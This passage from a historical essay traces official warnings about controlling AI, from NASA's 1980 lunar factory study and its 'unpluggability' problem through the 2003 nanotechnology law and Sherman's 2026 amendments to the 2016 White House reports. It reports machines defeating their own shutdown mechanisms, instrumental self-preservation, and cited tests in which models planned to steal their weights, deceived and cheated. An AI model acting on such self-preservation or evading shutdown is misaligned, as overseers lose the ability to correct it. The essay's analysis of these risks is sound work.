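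The team therefore thought it "nearly impossible, as with people" to guarantee the behaviour of such a machine. They added that people could teach machines right and wrong, and that machines would probably keep to a moral standard more faithfully than people do. The team gave no evidence for this, and it fits badly with their list of ways a machine could escape its rules.

The list shows that a machine could remove its rules, but not why it would. The team's reason was that designers might have to give a machine a survival instinct so that it could run unattended on the Moon. Bostrom gave a more general reason in 2012 with his argument about intermediate aims.

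### The cut-off and the plug

The section also proposes ways to stop the factories from replicating. One is a counter in the factory's instructions that would end replication after a fixed number of generations. Another is a signal from Earth that cuts the main power to one factory or to all of them. The team thought cutting the power would be fairly easy, because a factory makes its power in one place, while every cell of a living body makes its own. They expected engineers to have more trouble keeping the factories replicating than stopping them.

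The study team was less confident about machines of between 100 kilograms and 10 tons, which might multiply until people had almost no chance of controlling them. They suggested designing machines that became infertile when crowded, or building predator machines to take them apart. They claimed that predators whose numbers grew only linearly could hold down an exponentially growing population, provided that destruction was much faster than replication. This works only if the hunt starts while there are still few enough machines, because the number of new machines grows with the population while the number destroyed grows only with the number of predators.

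The objections the team had just raised also apply to the counter and the power cut, since a machine that can rewrite its instructions can rewrite a counter. The power cut has another problem. The team wanted the lunar machines to "resist corrupting signals and commands" from outside, so the machines would need a reliable way to recognise a genuine command. The team asked how machines should tell friend from enemy, but left the question open.

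The NASA team called the larger issue the unpluggability problem. Many people, they wrote, comfort themselves that they can always pull the plug if something goes wrong. The team doubted this for two reasons. First, the country might depend too heavily on its machines to turn them off. They asked whether it could unplug all its computers, or the Social Security Administration, and compared this to undoing the industrial revolution, which would kill hundreds of millions of people. Second, a machine might learn to stop people from pulling its plug, as people learn to defend themselves.

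The study team first asked whether engineers could build in a means of interruption that an outside agency could use and the machine could never get around. They then restated the question as whether it is impossible to build a machine that nobody can unplug. These are different questions, because even if engineers built one machine with a secure switch, somebody else could still build one without it.

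The team then reformulated the problem, asking what would be the least sophisticated machine "capable of discovering and circumventing a disabling mechanism placed within it". This question was more useful because an answer would tell designers when to start worrying. Their tentative view, which they credited to Jerry Gravander, one of the study's technology assessors, was that such a machine would probably need at least four abilities: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing its own programs, and altering its own physical structure, especially if the disabling mechanism was hardware. They wrote that research was urgently needed on whether these four were enough.

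The list covers only a machine that finds and disables its own switch. People's dependence on a machine, which the team had raised a page earlier, can keep it running even if it has no such ability. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point about current AI systems, which run in companies' data centres and bring in revenue the companies do not want to lose. According to the page, when companies saw models planning to steal their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, they found reasons to dismiss each incident. The book is meant to persuade people to stop building superintelligence, and a company might fairly discount a plan that a model produced in an artificial test, but companies would have a commercial reason to leave the systems on even if every such test were worthless.

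Officials at Britain's foreign ministry once asked an AI researcher whether people could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. In *Un-unpluggability*, an essay based on that conversation, the researcher lists six properties that make a system hard to switch off: rapid growth in power, growth or harmful aims that nobody notices, redundancy, dependence, the means to defend itself, and replication. NASA's team had discussed at least dependence, self-defence and replication. The essay does not cite the team, so the overlap does not show that NASA's study influenced it.

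### Machines that evolve

The most original part of section 5.5.2 applies natural selection to machines. The team pointed out that copies would differ, since a factory in new surroundings might need more of one machine and fewer of another, and that programs would pass from parent to offspring like genes. If one machine happened to neglect mining and spend its time making copies of itself, its offspring would do the same and soon outnumber the rest. Machines that repaired their own kind and dismantled others would spread in the same way, though nobody had programmed them to. Machines would then benefit from faking the signs of kinship to get repairs and energy, and others would benefit from detecting the fakes. Biologists had argued about whether this kind of reasoning explains human behaviour, because nobody could find the genes for selfishness or distrust. The team thought it might suit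 machines better, because a machine's behaviour really is in its program.

Software later provided some support. *More Recent Developments*, a chapter on the history of self-replicating machines, describes Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray built in the early 1990s. Programs in Tierra competed for memory and processor time to copy themselves, and small copying errors made their offspring vary. Parasites soon evolved. These were tiny programs that could not reproduce alone and used their neighbours' code to do so. Ray designed Tierra so that programs would vary, whereas the designers of a lunar factory would presumably try to prevent copying errors.

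Selection also weakens the team's conclusion about the four abilities. If a copying error damaged one factory's generation counter, its descendants would keep multiplying after the other factories had stopped, and none of the machines would need to form a concept or inspect itself to do so.

Dan Hendrycks has more recently argued that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources, and the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, consider how far selection can explain the development of advanced AI. The effects of selection depend largely on who does the selecting. While people decide which programs to copy, a program spreads by pleasing them, which may favour programs that only seem useful as well as those that are. The comparison with wild animals is closer for the machines NASA's team described, which would decide for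 themselves when to reproduce, hundreds of thousands of kilometres from the nearest engineer.

The team quoted a 1974 prediction that "Machines will make carbon-based life extinct" and called such views unduly pessimistic. In the long run, they wrote, humanity was either a way station in evolution or a dead end. People might dominate the machines, the machines might dominate people, or the two might live as separate species. The team was most excited by the possibility of a symbiosis, in which people would live inside vast habitats that copied themselves whenever they became full. Spread among many worlds, humanity could survive any disaster on one planet and could become immortal, though only as part of a larger system. They pointed out that machines already reproduced with human help, as many flowers do with the help of insects.

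The study was equally speculative about the machines' abilities. It compared brains and microprocessors by the number of bits each handles per second per kilogram, and found an "enormous disparity in potential intelligence". By this measure, a kilogram of microprocessors already outperformed a kilogram of brain by at least a million times in 1980, but computers then struggled to recognise objects in a picture, so the measure is a poor guide to intelligence.

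The team thought that if machines became as sophisticated as people, people might have no right to command them and should perhaps "quietly emancipate them". In the next section of the proceedings, on philosophy and religion, the team asked whether an intelligent robot that could reproduce would be a legal person and therefore a slave. They noted that modern law does not let parents enslave their children, and that people would be the makers of these machines. They also wondered whether more intelligent or sensitive machines should have rights superior to those of people. A machine with such rights could object to the remote power cut, but the team did not try to reconcile emancipation with control. They said only that it was "by no means a foregone conclusion" that people would want to keep ultimate control.

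### Building first

In the passage on unplugging such machines, the team wrote that it was "imperative" to study how to keep them beneficial before they came into wide use. Its formal recommendations focused instead on achieving replicating systems "in the shortest reasonable time".

| Recommendation to NASA | Timing |
|---|---|
| Develop a simple replicating system in the laboratory | Immediately |
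| Support research on lunar materials, lunar resources and automated factories | None given |
| Build an automated factory on the Moon, which people could reprogram from a distance | To begin operation early in the next century |
| Study replicating factories in orbit and on other planets | None given |
| Study the social, political, military and economic consequences, and unresolved issues | None given |

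Only the last recommendation leaves room for research on control, and the others do not depend on its results. It refers to an appendix of open questions that omits the unpluggability problem but includes whether people might one day no longer understand what their machines were doing, and whether the machines' interests would then diverge from theirs. The appendix also describes a scenario in which machines keep people happy with the information they request, while spending most of their time on matters beyond human understanding.

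The team also drafted a call for research proposals with 24 topics. The closest to the warning were "command and control of large-scale systems", and consciousness, goal-directed behaviour and free will in such systems. NASA's *Technology Assessment of Advanced Automation for Space Missions* lists six technology needs that the study as a whole identified as being of "maximum importance and urgency". They included learning, communication between people and machines, and remote-controlled robots, but not keeping control of a machine that can alter itself. Freitas and Gilbreath printed a note explaining that the cover painting placed human beings in the centre because "we believe" they "will continue to play a controlling role" in space.

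NASA did not act on the recommendations or the warning. Frosch left when the administration changed in 1981, and his successors decided not to fund the factory. Von Tiesenhausen submitted an official proposal for a new study of replicating systems, but nothing seems to have come of it. Charles Rosen, who had founded the robotics division of Stanford Research Institute, tried to interest the National Science Foundation and also failed. In June 1983 Frosch wrote to Freitas that he still thought the subject important but knew of nobody working seriously on it. A paper in *Space Solar Power Review* found that NASA had done little relevant research beyond two general papers by von Tiesenhausen.

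NASA continued to work on automation for the space station. The law authorising the station required the agency to set up an advisory committee on automation and robotics, according to SRI International, a California research institute whose scientists had lectured to the summer study. A companion SRI report covered practical topics such as remote-controlled robots, sensors, planning programs and the interface between astronaut and machine. Eight NASA centres then contributed to a programme plan, *Systems Autonomy Technology* (1987). Freitas and Merkle trace the summer study's influence to technical papers, a master's thesis, another novel by Hogan and several online fan clubs, but mention no government research on control.

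This is probably partly because the team had tied its warning to a particular machine. Once NASA had dropped the factory, no official had a reason to pay for research on switching it off. Vinge's 1993 talk did not come out of any NASA programme on the subject.

Engineers who still hoped to build such a factory continued to discuss how to control it. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben discuss their own concept for a lunar machine that copies itself, and ask whether designers should control such machines by denying them the ability to evolve. Freitas returned to the problem in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, his 2004 book with Merkle. The book cites a test that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had proposed: checking that no likely copying error could turn a replicator into a different one that also works. Merkle had made a simpler suggestion in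 1989, to leave sexual reproduction out of the machines because it speeds up evolution.

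## The US nanotechnology law of 2003 and Congressman Brad Sherman

In December 2003 a version of the warning entered American law. The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act created a federal programme for research on nanotechnology, which is science and engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules, from about 1 to 100 billionths of a metre. The Act ordered the programme to consider, among other things, artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". That phrase began with an amendment by Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, who was still trying to get Congress to act on the subject in 2026.

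### Joy's essay

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in the April 2000 issue of *Wired* magazine. The House Committee on Science summarised his argument in *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), the printed record of a hearing. Joy thought that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together threatened to make people "an endangered species", because they could lead to intelligent, self-copying robots too small to see. He combined two dangers, intelligence and self-replication, that NASA's study team had treated separately.

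The committee's staff noted that many experts considered this science fiction, but that the essay had started a debate. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, in which swarms of such robots hunt people, brought the idea to a wider public in November 2002.

Sherman raised the subject in a House speech on 17 May 2000, a few weeks after Joy's essay appeared. The timing suggests that Joy prompted him but does not prove it. Sherman could bring AI into a debate about nanotechnology because he counted two routes to higher intelligence, genetic engineering and computer engineering, as "wet" and "dry" nanotechnology. Engineers also expected the flat silicon chip to reach its limits, and hoped that circuits built from molecules would keep computers improving after that.

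### The hearing of 9 April 2003

The Committee on Science held the hearing to consider the social effects of nanotechnology and H.R. 766, a bill to fund nanotechnology research. Both parties supported the bill. According to the Congressional Record (2003), the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university science, predicted a worldwide nanotechnology market of $1 trillion by 2015.

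Most members who wanted research on ethics were worried about public opinion. They had watched European consumers reject genetically modified food and did not want the same to happen to nanotechnology. Ralph Hall, the committee's senior Democrat, also mentioned nuclear power and stem cell therapies as technologies that had suffered from public distrust. Sherman wanted research on ethics for a different reason, which was that he thought nanotechnology research might produce a rival to humanity.

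Sherman told the committee that intelligence was "the most explosive thing in the universe", since it had given people nuclear fusion. He pointed out that less than a decade had passed between Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about the possibility of a nuclear explosion and the need for a system to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. He then asked the four witnesses how many years it would take nanotechnology to produce an intelligence that surpassed any known human one, and told them to pick a date too distant for anyone to hold them to it.

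| Witness | Main concern about nanotechnology | Years until it surpasses human intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and AI entrepreneur | Devices that copy themselves, especially if someone releases them on purpose | 26 |
| Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University | Effects on health and the environment of tiny particles already in use | 45 |
| Langdon Winner, a political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute | Harm that nobody can reverse | "I hope never" |
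| Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology | Deliberate abuse, including new weapons | 25 to 30 |

The answers put the date between 2028 and 2048. They are weak evidence about AI, because Sherman invited the witnesses to shout out a number and nobody asked them to defend it. Two of the three numbers also came from people whose work was to promote a technological revolution. Nobody on the panel except Winner objected to the question. Peterson said she was surprised to hear it in Congress, and added that a picture of the world in thirty years that does not sound like science fiction is certainly wrong.

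Winner asked why the public should pay to produce "an eventual race of post-humans". Kurzweil replied that there would be no successor species. He said people with Parkinson's disease already had computers in their brains, and he expected machines to extend human beings in the same way. Colvin agreed with him, but she thought such possibilities were too distant to study with much accuracy. She also thought many proposals for self-replicating machines were untenable.

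David Wu, a Democrat from Oregon, asked why a microscopic machine that copied itself should be easier to build when nobody could build a full-sized one like NASA's lunar factory. Kurzweil answered that living cells already copy themselves. Peterson said that large machines have imperfect parts, while a molecule either has each atom in the right place or does not. Kurzweil also mentioned the artificial replacements for parts of the blood designed by Robert Freitas, one of the four members of NASA's lunar factory team, but the factory does not seem to have influenced the bill.

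### Who would pay for the ethics

Colvin proposed that the government spend 5 percent of its nanotechnology budget on the social, ethical and environmental effects of the research. According to the NSF's summary, *Hearing on H.R. 766, The Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), Kurzweil endorsed the figure in his closing remarks and Sherman praised it.

There was a good argument for reserving money for research on the social effects of nanotechnology. In 2001 the NSF invited such proposals as one of several optional extras in its general competition. Few researchers applied, and the foundation funded none of them. Social scientists had to compete with physicists and engineers for the same grants, and no social scientists sat on the review committees.

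Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, objected that the plan would put sociology and literature majors in charge of engineers and would give a platform to "the very nuts" who had turned Europe against genetically modified crops. Kurzweil answered that Europe's troubles with the crops had come from culture and politics, so scientists needed help from people who understood both.

Winner had another reason to think the money might do little good. He had seen ethicists grow so close to the researchers they worked with that they raised only trivial issues, to avoid offending them. Colvin wanted nanotechnology researchers to decide which future technologies were realistic enough for social scientists to study. That would keep the research grounded in fact but let the least worried people choose the subjects. By her account, most academic researchers in the field doubted the more dramatic predictions,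 so they were unlikely to choose superhuman AI.

On 1 May 2003 the committee adopted Sherman's amendment clarifying that research on social and ethical concerns included the possible development of "nonhuman intelligence". It then rejected his other amendment, which would have reserved 5 percent of the budget, after a lively argument about whether Congress should fix an amount (both votes reported in Semiconductor Digest, *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House*, 2003). The bill authorised $2.36 billion over three years, so 5 percent would have been about $118 million.

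Sherman and Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat whose district included Rice University, won a smaller concession. Their amendment required an annual report to Congress on how much each agency spent on these concerns. Congress would learn whether the agencies were neglecting the subject, but the bill gave it no power to make them spend more.

When the House debated the bill on 7 May, Sherman spoke partly to fill time until the Republican speakers arrived. He said a new intelligence might protect people, compete with them or keep them as pets. In his view, the problem would not arrive in that decade, but working out how to deal with it would take more than a decade. He had just spent two days at a Foresight Institute conference in California, where he talked with Eric Drexler, who had popularised the idea of molecular machines. He also met members of the Singularity Institute there, a small organisation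 that worked on the dangers of advanced AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Other members were more concerned about toxicity. Bell wanted the bill to name toxicological studies, because researchers had found scar tissue in the lungs of rats and mice exposed to carbon nanotubes. Sherwood Boehlert, the committee's Republican chairman, objected that the bill should not specify topics so closely, although its text already named nonhuman intelligence.

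### What the Act requires

The Act became law on 3 December 2003. The clause now stands in the United States Code's chapter *Nanotechnology Research and Development* (2018), at 15 U.S.C. 7501(b)(10). It concerns "ethical, legal, environmental, and other appropriate societal concerns", and says that these include the possible use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and its use "in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The programme must ensure that such concerns "are considered during the development of nanotechnology". The clause lists four ways of doing this:

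- setting up a research programme to identify the concerns, and spreading its results widely;
- requiring the nanotechnology research centres that the programme funds to include work on them;
- combining this research with the technical research as far as possible;
- holding regular public discussions, for example through citizens' panels.

The duty falls on the president, who must carry out the programme through federal agencies, the White House's science and technology council and a new coordination office. University centres take on part of the duty when they accept programme funding. The clause places no duties on private companies and does not forbid anyone to build anything. It also does not define human capacity or set a test for whether a machine has exceeded it. An agency could satisfy the wording with a study of privacy or toxic dust, because AI is only one example in a broad category.

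The House bill said that concerns about "the possible development of nonhuman intelligence" would be "addressed". The wording changed between May and December, and the House debate does not show who changed it. The final text is narrower, since an engineered animal would count as a nonhuman intelligence but not usually as artificial intelligence. It is also more pointed, because it refers to machines that surpass people. But it says only that the concerns would be "considered", which is a weaker requirement.

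Other sections require the science council to send Congress the annual spending figures that Sherman and Bell had wanted, and an advisory panel to judge whether the programme deals adequately with social concerns. The National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academy of Sciences, must review the whole programme regularly. Its first review had to include a study of whether the country needed standards for developing nanotechnology responsibly. Congress named six subjects for that study, including self-replicating machines, their release into nature, and the use of nanotechnology in developing AI. So for a short time the law required an expert body to look at both dangers that NASA's team had described. It did not require the National Research Council to recommend anything, or the agencies to follow a recommendation.

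### What became of the clause

The best evidence on what followed is *Nanotechnology* (2007), a study that Congress's Joint Economic Committee issued under the name of Jim Saxton, a New Jersey Republican. The committee reported that discussion had centred on the health risks of nanoparticles and the need for more public participation. It found "relatively little serious debate" among policymakers about long-term threats to humanity's existence. The committee approved of the programme's purpose, which it described as going forward boldly while looking for risks.

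The National Academy's first review under the Act had come out in 2006. The Joint Economic Committee cited the review's findings that little was known about the effects of nanomaterials on health and the environment, and that the agencies were coordinating their work well. The programme claimed to spend about $35 million a year on health, safety and environmental research, while outside experts wanted $50 million to $200 million. This dispute was about toxicology, and the committee's account shows no sign that any of the money was spent on superhuman AI.

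Congress amended the nanotechnology chapter in January 2017, changing the timetable for plans and reviews. It left the clause on AI as it was.

Yet the same study included a short section on what it called the Singularity, the point after which, in Vinge's account, people can no longer predict events. Mihail Roco, a leading official in nanotechnology policy, had divided the field's development into four stages, from passive materials such as stain-resistant cloth to molecular devices, which he expected around 2015 to 2020. The Joint Economic Committee added a fifth possible stage, "2020 and beyond", in which intelligent machines would make discoveries too complex for people. The committee relied on Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* and left readers to decide whether to believe him.

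The committee made a mathematical mistake when it wrote that the growth rate of every exponential curve eventually becomes almost infinite. If computing power doubles every two years, it becomes very large but is still finite at any date. To reach infinity by a fixed date, each doubling has to take less time than the one before. If the first took two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, the total time would approach four years, however many doublings there were. Good's intelligence explosion could work like this if each generation of machines designed the next in half the time. Kurzweil had told the 2003 hearing that generations of technology were getting shorter, and that they lasted two to four years then but would last one or two years a decade later. That claim needs its own evidence, because steady exponential growth does not imply it.

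The committee also answered Joy. It identified three fears in his essay:

- **Tiny machines that multiply out of control.** The committee thought most scientists had discredited this, since nobody knew how to build such machines or where they would get their energy. Drexler, who had first described the danger, now thought it the wrong issue to focus on.
- **New diseases made on purpose.** The committee took this seriously. It noted that biological weapons need much less capital than nuclear ones and are easier to hide, but saw no way to remove the risk without giving up cures for cancer and genetic disease.
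- **An intelligence superior to people's that may not act in their interest.** The committee thought Joy was probably right about the direction of technology and wrong about the harm. Past technologies had brought far more benefit than danger, and people had found ways to manage even the worst dangers.

The last reply is weak. People managed past technologies because they understood them better than the technologies understood people, and they would lose that advantage at the committee's own fifth stage. The committee also argued that a severely harmful product can be taken off the market fairly quickly. That is true of a toxic sunscreen, but NASA's team had explained in 1980 why it might not be true of a machine that people depend on or that can resist being switched off.

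### Sherman's washing machine

In a 2005 address to graduates of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), Sherman predicted a self-aware computer with far more than human intelligence by around 2035. *Congressman Sherman Speech on Artificial Intelligence* (Sherman, 2007), the updated text of a speech he gave to a conference on health technology, is the fullest statement of his position. He argued, as Good had, that intelligent computers would help to build more intelligent ones. He also said that the experts at the 2003 hearing had agreed on roughly 25 years, although one had said 45 and another had declined to give a number.

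His main argument was about ambition, by which he meant a survival instinct and a desire to change the world in order to survive. His washing machine did not care whether he turned it off, he said, but his pet mouse did, because it had evolved and living things that did not try to survive left no descendants. A computer had no such history, so it might become very intelligent and remain a tool. He had therefore urged DARPA, formerly ARPA, to develop computers that were as useful as possible without self-awareness, "or at least ambition". He did not say whether the agency had answered.

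Sherman's distinction between intelligence and ambition is sound, and it anticipated part of Bostrom's 2012 argument. But if Bostrom was right about intermediate aims, leaving out a survival instinct is not enough. The washing machine is harmless because it does not plan how to reach a goal. To follow Sherman's advice, designers would have to build a machine that pursues goals well without protecting its ability to pursue them, which is harder than leaving out an instinct.

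Sherman was more worried about genetic engineering, because he thought anything made from DNA would inherit ambition. In 2008, as chair of the House subcommittee on nonproliferation, which dealt with the spread of nuclear and biological weapons, he held a hearing on human enhancement as a possible arms race between countries. As with weapons, if one country made its scientists or soldiers cleverer, its rivals would feel pressure to follow, even if they had ethical objections.

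He later said the hearing had considered whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 could be a model for controlling such technologies. The comparison is limited because inspectors can look for enriched uranium, which is scarce and hard to make, but a laboratory that edits genes looks much like one that cures disease. The nearest equivalent for AI is the large amount of computing that the most capable models require, which is why later laws used compute thresholds.

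### The proposals of 2026

On 14 June 2026 Sherman returned to UCLA and quoted his 2005 prediction to the graduating class. His office published the speech as *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later* (2026). "Despite my consistent efforts," he said, the existential threat remained unaddressed. He thought a pause in AI research was unlikely because people would always say China would go ahead. He still hoped countries would work together to keep the power of intelligence "a human monopoly".

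Sherman described AI as a big box and proposed putting a small box on top of it to watch for and prevent self-awareness, ambition, a survival instinct and self-direction. His bill, which his office describes in *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, would authorise grants and a research programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop ways of doing this. He drafted it in consultation with Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and is president of the institute whose staff Sherman had met in 2003. The early warning and the later bill are therefore connected by people as well as by similar ideas.

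The case for the bill is partly overstated. Sherman's office claimed that almost nobody was researching how to prevent AI from developing its own objectives, but by then AI companies and some governments were funding such work, on a far smaller scale than work on making AI more capable. His two 2026 texts are also inconsistent. He told the graduates that the most powerful computers built so far did not seem to mind being unplugged, while his office's page on the bill cited research in which AI models deceived, cheated and even plotted murder to achieve a goal. A more serious problem is that nobody has a reliable test for self-awareness, and a system could become dangerous without it. Deception and attempts to avoid shutdown would be more definite things to monitor for.

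Four days after the speech, he filed two amendments to the annual defence bill, H.R. 8800. In *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, Sherman (2026) proposed a "sense of Congress", a formal statement of opinion. It called on the government to work with the companies that build frontier AI on research "to control the ability of artificial intelligence systems" to become ambitious or self-aware, to preserve or copy themselves, or to set their own goals. A sense of Congress is not binding, so this text would have been weaker in law than the 2003 clause.

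The other text had more substance. In a second *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), Sherman proposed to widen a definition in the bill so that it would also cover an AI process that might have any of the following:

- the capability to threaten the continuity of government or the military chain of command, or to cause "widespread loss of human oversight or control" of advanced AI, critical infrastructure or essential government functions;
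- signs of self-awareness, such as keeping and using a model of itself over time;
- signs of ambition, which the amendment took to include misalignment (goals that differ from those its makers intended), AI that improves itself, hacking, and deception in pursuit of uncontrollable goals;
- signs of "self-preservation as an instrumental strategy" or of avoiding shutdown.

The last item is Bostrom's argument in legislative form. In 2007 Sherman looked for a survival instinct, and in 2026 he was also looking for a machine that protects itself as a means to another goal. The item mentions "instrumental goal presentation", which is probably an error for "goal preservation".

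Under the rule that the House Rules Committee proposed for H.R. 8800, members could offer only the amendments that the committee had selected and printed in its report. It is unclear whether the committee selected either of Sherman's amendments. The House did adopt other amendments on AI. According to the House Republican Cloakroom's list for H.R. 8800, several were in a package that members passed by voice vote, including a strategy for spreading AI through the Defense Department and a report on attacks and fraud that use AI. Those proposals concern how people use AI, while Sherman's concern the possibility that people could lose control of it.

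### Whether the clause mattered

The 2003 clause arguably had no practical effect. Congress gave it no funding, let the agencies choose among a wide range of concerns, and left the choice mostly to researchers who thought superhuman AI was remote. The clause was also tied to the wrong technology, as NASA's warning had been tied to a lunar factory. Chips with nanoscale parts helped AI advance, but the systems that alarmed people in the 2020s came from private companies training very large models, and the Act placed no duties on those companies.

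The other reading, which has some merit, is that the clause and the hearing behind it made superintelligence a subject that members of Congress could raise without embarrassment. Sherman asked a question in 2003 that surprised even a professional futurist, and four years later a Republican's study discussed the Singularity. Sherman could also cite the testimony of invited experts when he spoke about the danger.

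But the hearing explains this better than the law does. The 2007 study took its account of the danger from Joy and Kurzweil, whose writings its staff could have read even if the clause had never passed. Most of Congress did not take up the subject until the 2020s, when capable AI systems and warnings from their makers had given members more urgent reasons. Sherman seems to have found little use for the clause. His 2007 speech cites the April 2003 hearing in a footnote, and at UCLA in 2026 he recalled his 2005 speech and his 2008 hearings, but he did not mention the Act on either occasion.

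## The White House reports of 2016

On 12 October 2016 the Obama White House published a report on artificial intelligence in which officials considered whether the prospect of superintelligence should change government policy. They concluded that long-term concerns about "super-intelligent General AI" should "have little impact on current ...". There is no sign that Sherman's clause of 2003 prompted this work.

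### How officials made the report

Ed Felten, a deputy chief technology officer at the White House, announced the project on 3 May 2016 and promised four public workshops. Fortune (2016) reported that the workshops were meant to discuss the pros and cons of AI. Smarter machines could work in mines and waste sites, but they could also take people's jobs or cause harm as autonomous weapons.

That month the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government, set up a subcommittee on machine learning and AI with Felten as one of its two chairs. Twenty departments and agencies had seats, including the CIA, the NSA and NASA. Staff at all three had written about thinking machines decades earlier.

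The White House held five workshops between 24 May and 7 July, each with a university or professional body. One, in Pittsburgh, covered safety and control. More than 2,000 people attended in person. The White House also asked the public for written comments and received 161, which Felten and Lyons (2016) released in September.

The National Science and Technology Council published the subcommittee's findings as *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In June the subcommittee had also asked the officials who coordinate federal computing research to write a plan for government-funded work on AI. The council published that plan, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), on the same day as the report.

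### What the public told the White House

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose members Sherman had met in 2003 when it had a different name, sent in comments and later collected extracts from other people's. In MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, Nate Soares of MIRI explains that researchers fear a machine will pursue its programmed goal all too well, and that the goal will not be what people meant. He says their worries have little to do with films in which a machine becomes conscious and rebels. His colleague Andrew Critch wrote that machine learning had advanced quickly because researchers built things to see what would happen, but he thought nobody should build a superintelligent machine that way. He wanted researchers to copy computer security specialists, who spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems.

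Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford listed four research problems that it considered ready for funding:

- **Scalable oversight:** keeping a learning system on course when people can seldom check its work.
- **Interruptibility:** removing any incentive for a system to resist when people try to stop it.
- **Reward hacking:** preventing a system from meeting the letter of its objective in a destructive way, for example by causing problems so that it can earn rewards for solving them.
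- **Value learning:** working out what people want from their behaviour, even when they do not act rationally.

Interruptibility is similar to the unpluggability problem that NASA's team had left open in 1980. The Oxford researchers were already working on interruptibility with Google DeepMind.

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, reminded the White House of I. J. Good's attempt to estimate the value of an ultraintelligent machine. Good started from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100 billion to Britain, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much. Good added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might instead do harm on that scale.

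Other respondents thought the fear was a distraction. The US Chamber of Commerce wrote that worries about rogue AI assume that machines can become sentient, the misunderstanding Soares had tried to correct. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in novels and high-school debating clubs. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. But it called for urgent research on safety and suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of machine decisions in some settings so that people could oversee them.

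Soares recommended against broad regulation because experts were very uncertain about the future and AI could do a lot of good in the meantime. He asked for technical research and for incentives for developers to cooperate rather than race. He later called for a halt, but in 2016 officials could fairly conclude that even people who feared superintelligence were not asking for a law against it.

### The argument for leaving policy alone

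The council's technology committee described Good's intelligence explosion accurately. It added in a footnote that such runaway growth was far from certain, because machine intelligence might go on rising gradually even after it passed the human level. The committee's reasoning was as follows:

1. General AI, another name for AGI, is decades away or more.
2. In the near to medium term, the right policies are "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears are justified.
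3. The best way to prepare for the speculative risks is to deal with present ones, such as failures of security, privacy and safety, while also paying for research on longer-term capabilities.
4. Superintelligence therefore deserves some attention, but should not be the main driver of policy.

The committee's argument depends mainly on the claim that the right policies are the same whether or not the danger is real. If they are, officials do not need to know who is right. But the committee made that claim only for the near to medium term, so its argument also depends on general AI being further off than that.

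Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI*, published the same day, quoted the verdict and gave only one reason for it, that general AI was far off. Readers of such coverage could easily have missed the condition that the government also fund long-term research.

### Was general AI decades away?

In 2016 there were good reasons to think so. The program that had just beaten a champion at the board game Go could not do anything else without extensive re-engineering. Experts had also been too optimistic before. The report gave the example of Herbert Simon, later a member of Kennedy's cybernetics panel, who predicted in 1957 that a computer would outplay people at chess within ten years, though it took forty.

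The officials were nevertheless more confident than their evidence justified. The report's cover letter called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years, or by 2036. Yet the report cited a survey of AI researchers, which Bostrom had helped to run, in which half the respondents thought general AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. Those respondents would hardly have called it very unlikely by 2036. A footnote put the range of expert opinion at anywhere from 2030 to centuries away. Another cited a review that found forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than tossing a coin, which is a reason to doubt predictions that general AI was distant as well as predictions that it was near. The main report described a "current consensus" among private-sector experts, but the research plan published beside it acknowledged that there was "no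 general consensus", only a majority view.

The officials had also asked researchers how the government would know that general AI was getting close. The researchers gave three kinds of answer, which now serve as a rough test of the forecast.

| Sign that general AI may be near | Example in the 2016 report | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One system handles broad, loosely defined tasks | A robot that does all routine housework as well as a person | AI agents carry out long software projects; household robots have developed more slowly |
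| One method replaces many separate ones | A single method for problems that used to need several | Models of the same basic design translate, write programs, describe pictures and prove theorems |
| Learning transfers from one task to another | A model trained to translate English into Spanish quickly learns to translate Chinese into French, or to write Russian poetry | Ordinary for a large language model |

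The 20 years are only half over, and people still disagree about whether any existing system counts as AGI. But the "broad chasm" that officials saw between narrow and general AI has shrunk much faster than they expected, mostly through machine learning on large amounts of data, the technique they were already watching.

### Were the right policies the same either way?

This claim was reasonable when the committee made it, since the most worried respondents wanted research and the committee recommended research, but even then it was not quite true. Soares's proposal to discourage a race between developers makes much more sense to someone who fears what the race might produce. A government that saw a one-in-twenty chance of losing control of a superintelligence would also spend far more on preventing it than a government that considered the idea fiction.

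The policies later diverged. The European Union's compute threshold and President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government, are hard to explain as measures for privacy or ordinary product safety. The committee had not said how long the near to medium term would last, so its conclusion had no review date.

### Does work on present risks prepare for later ones?

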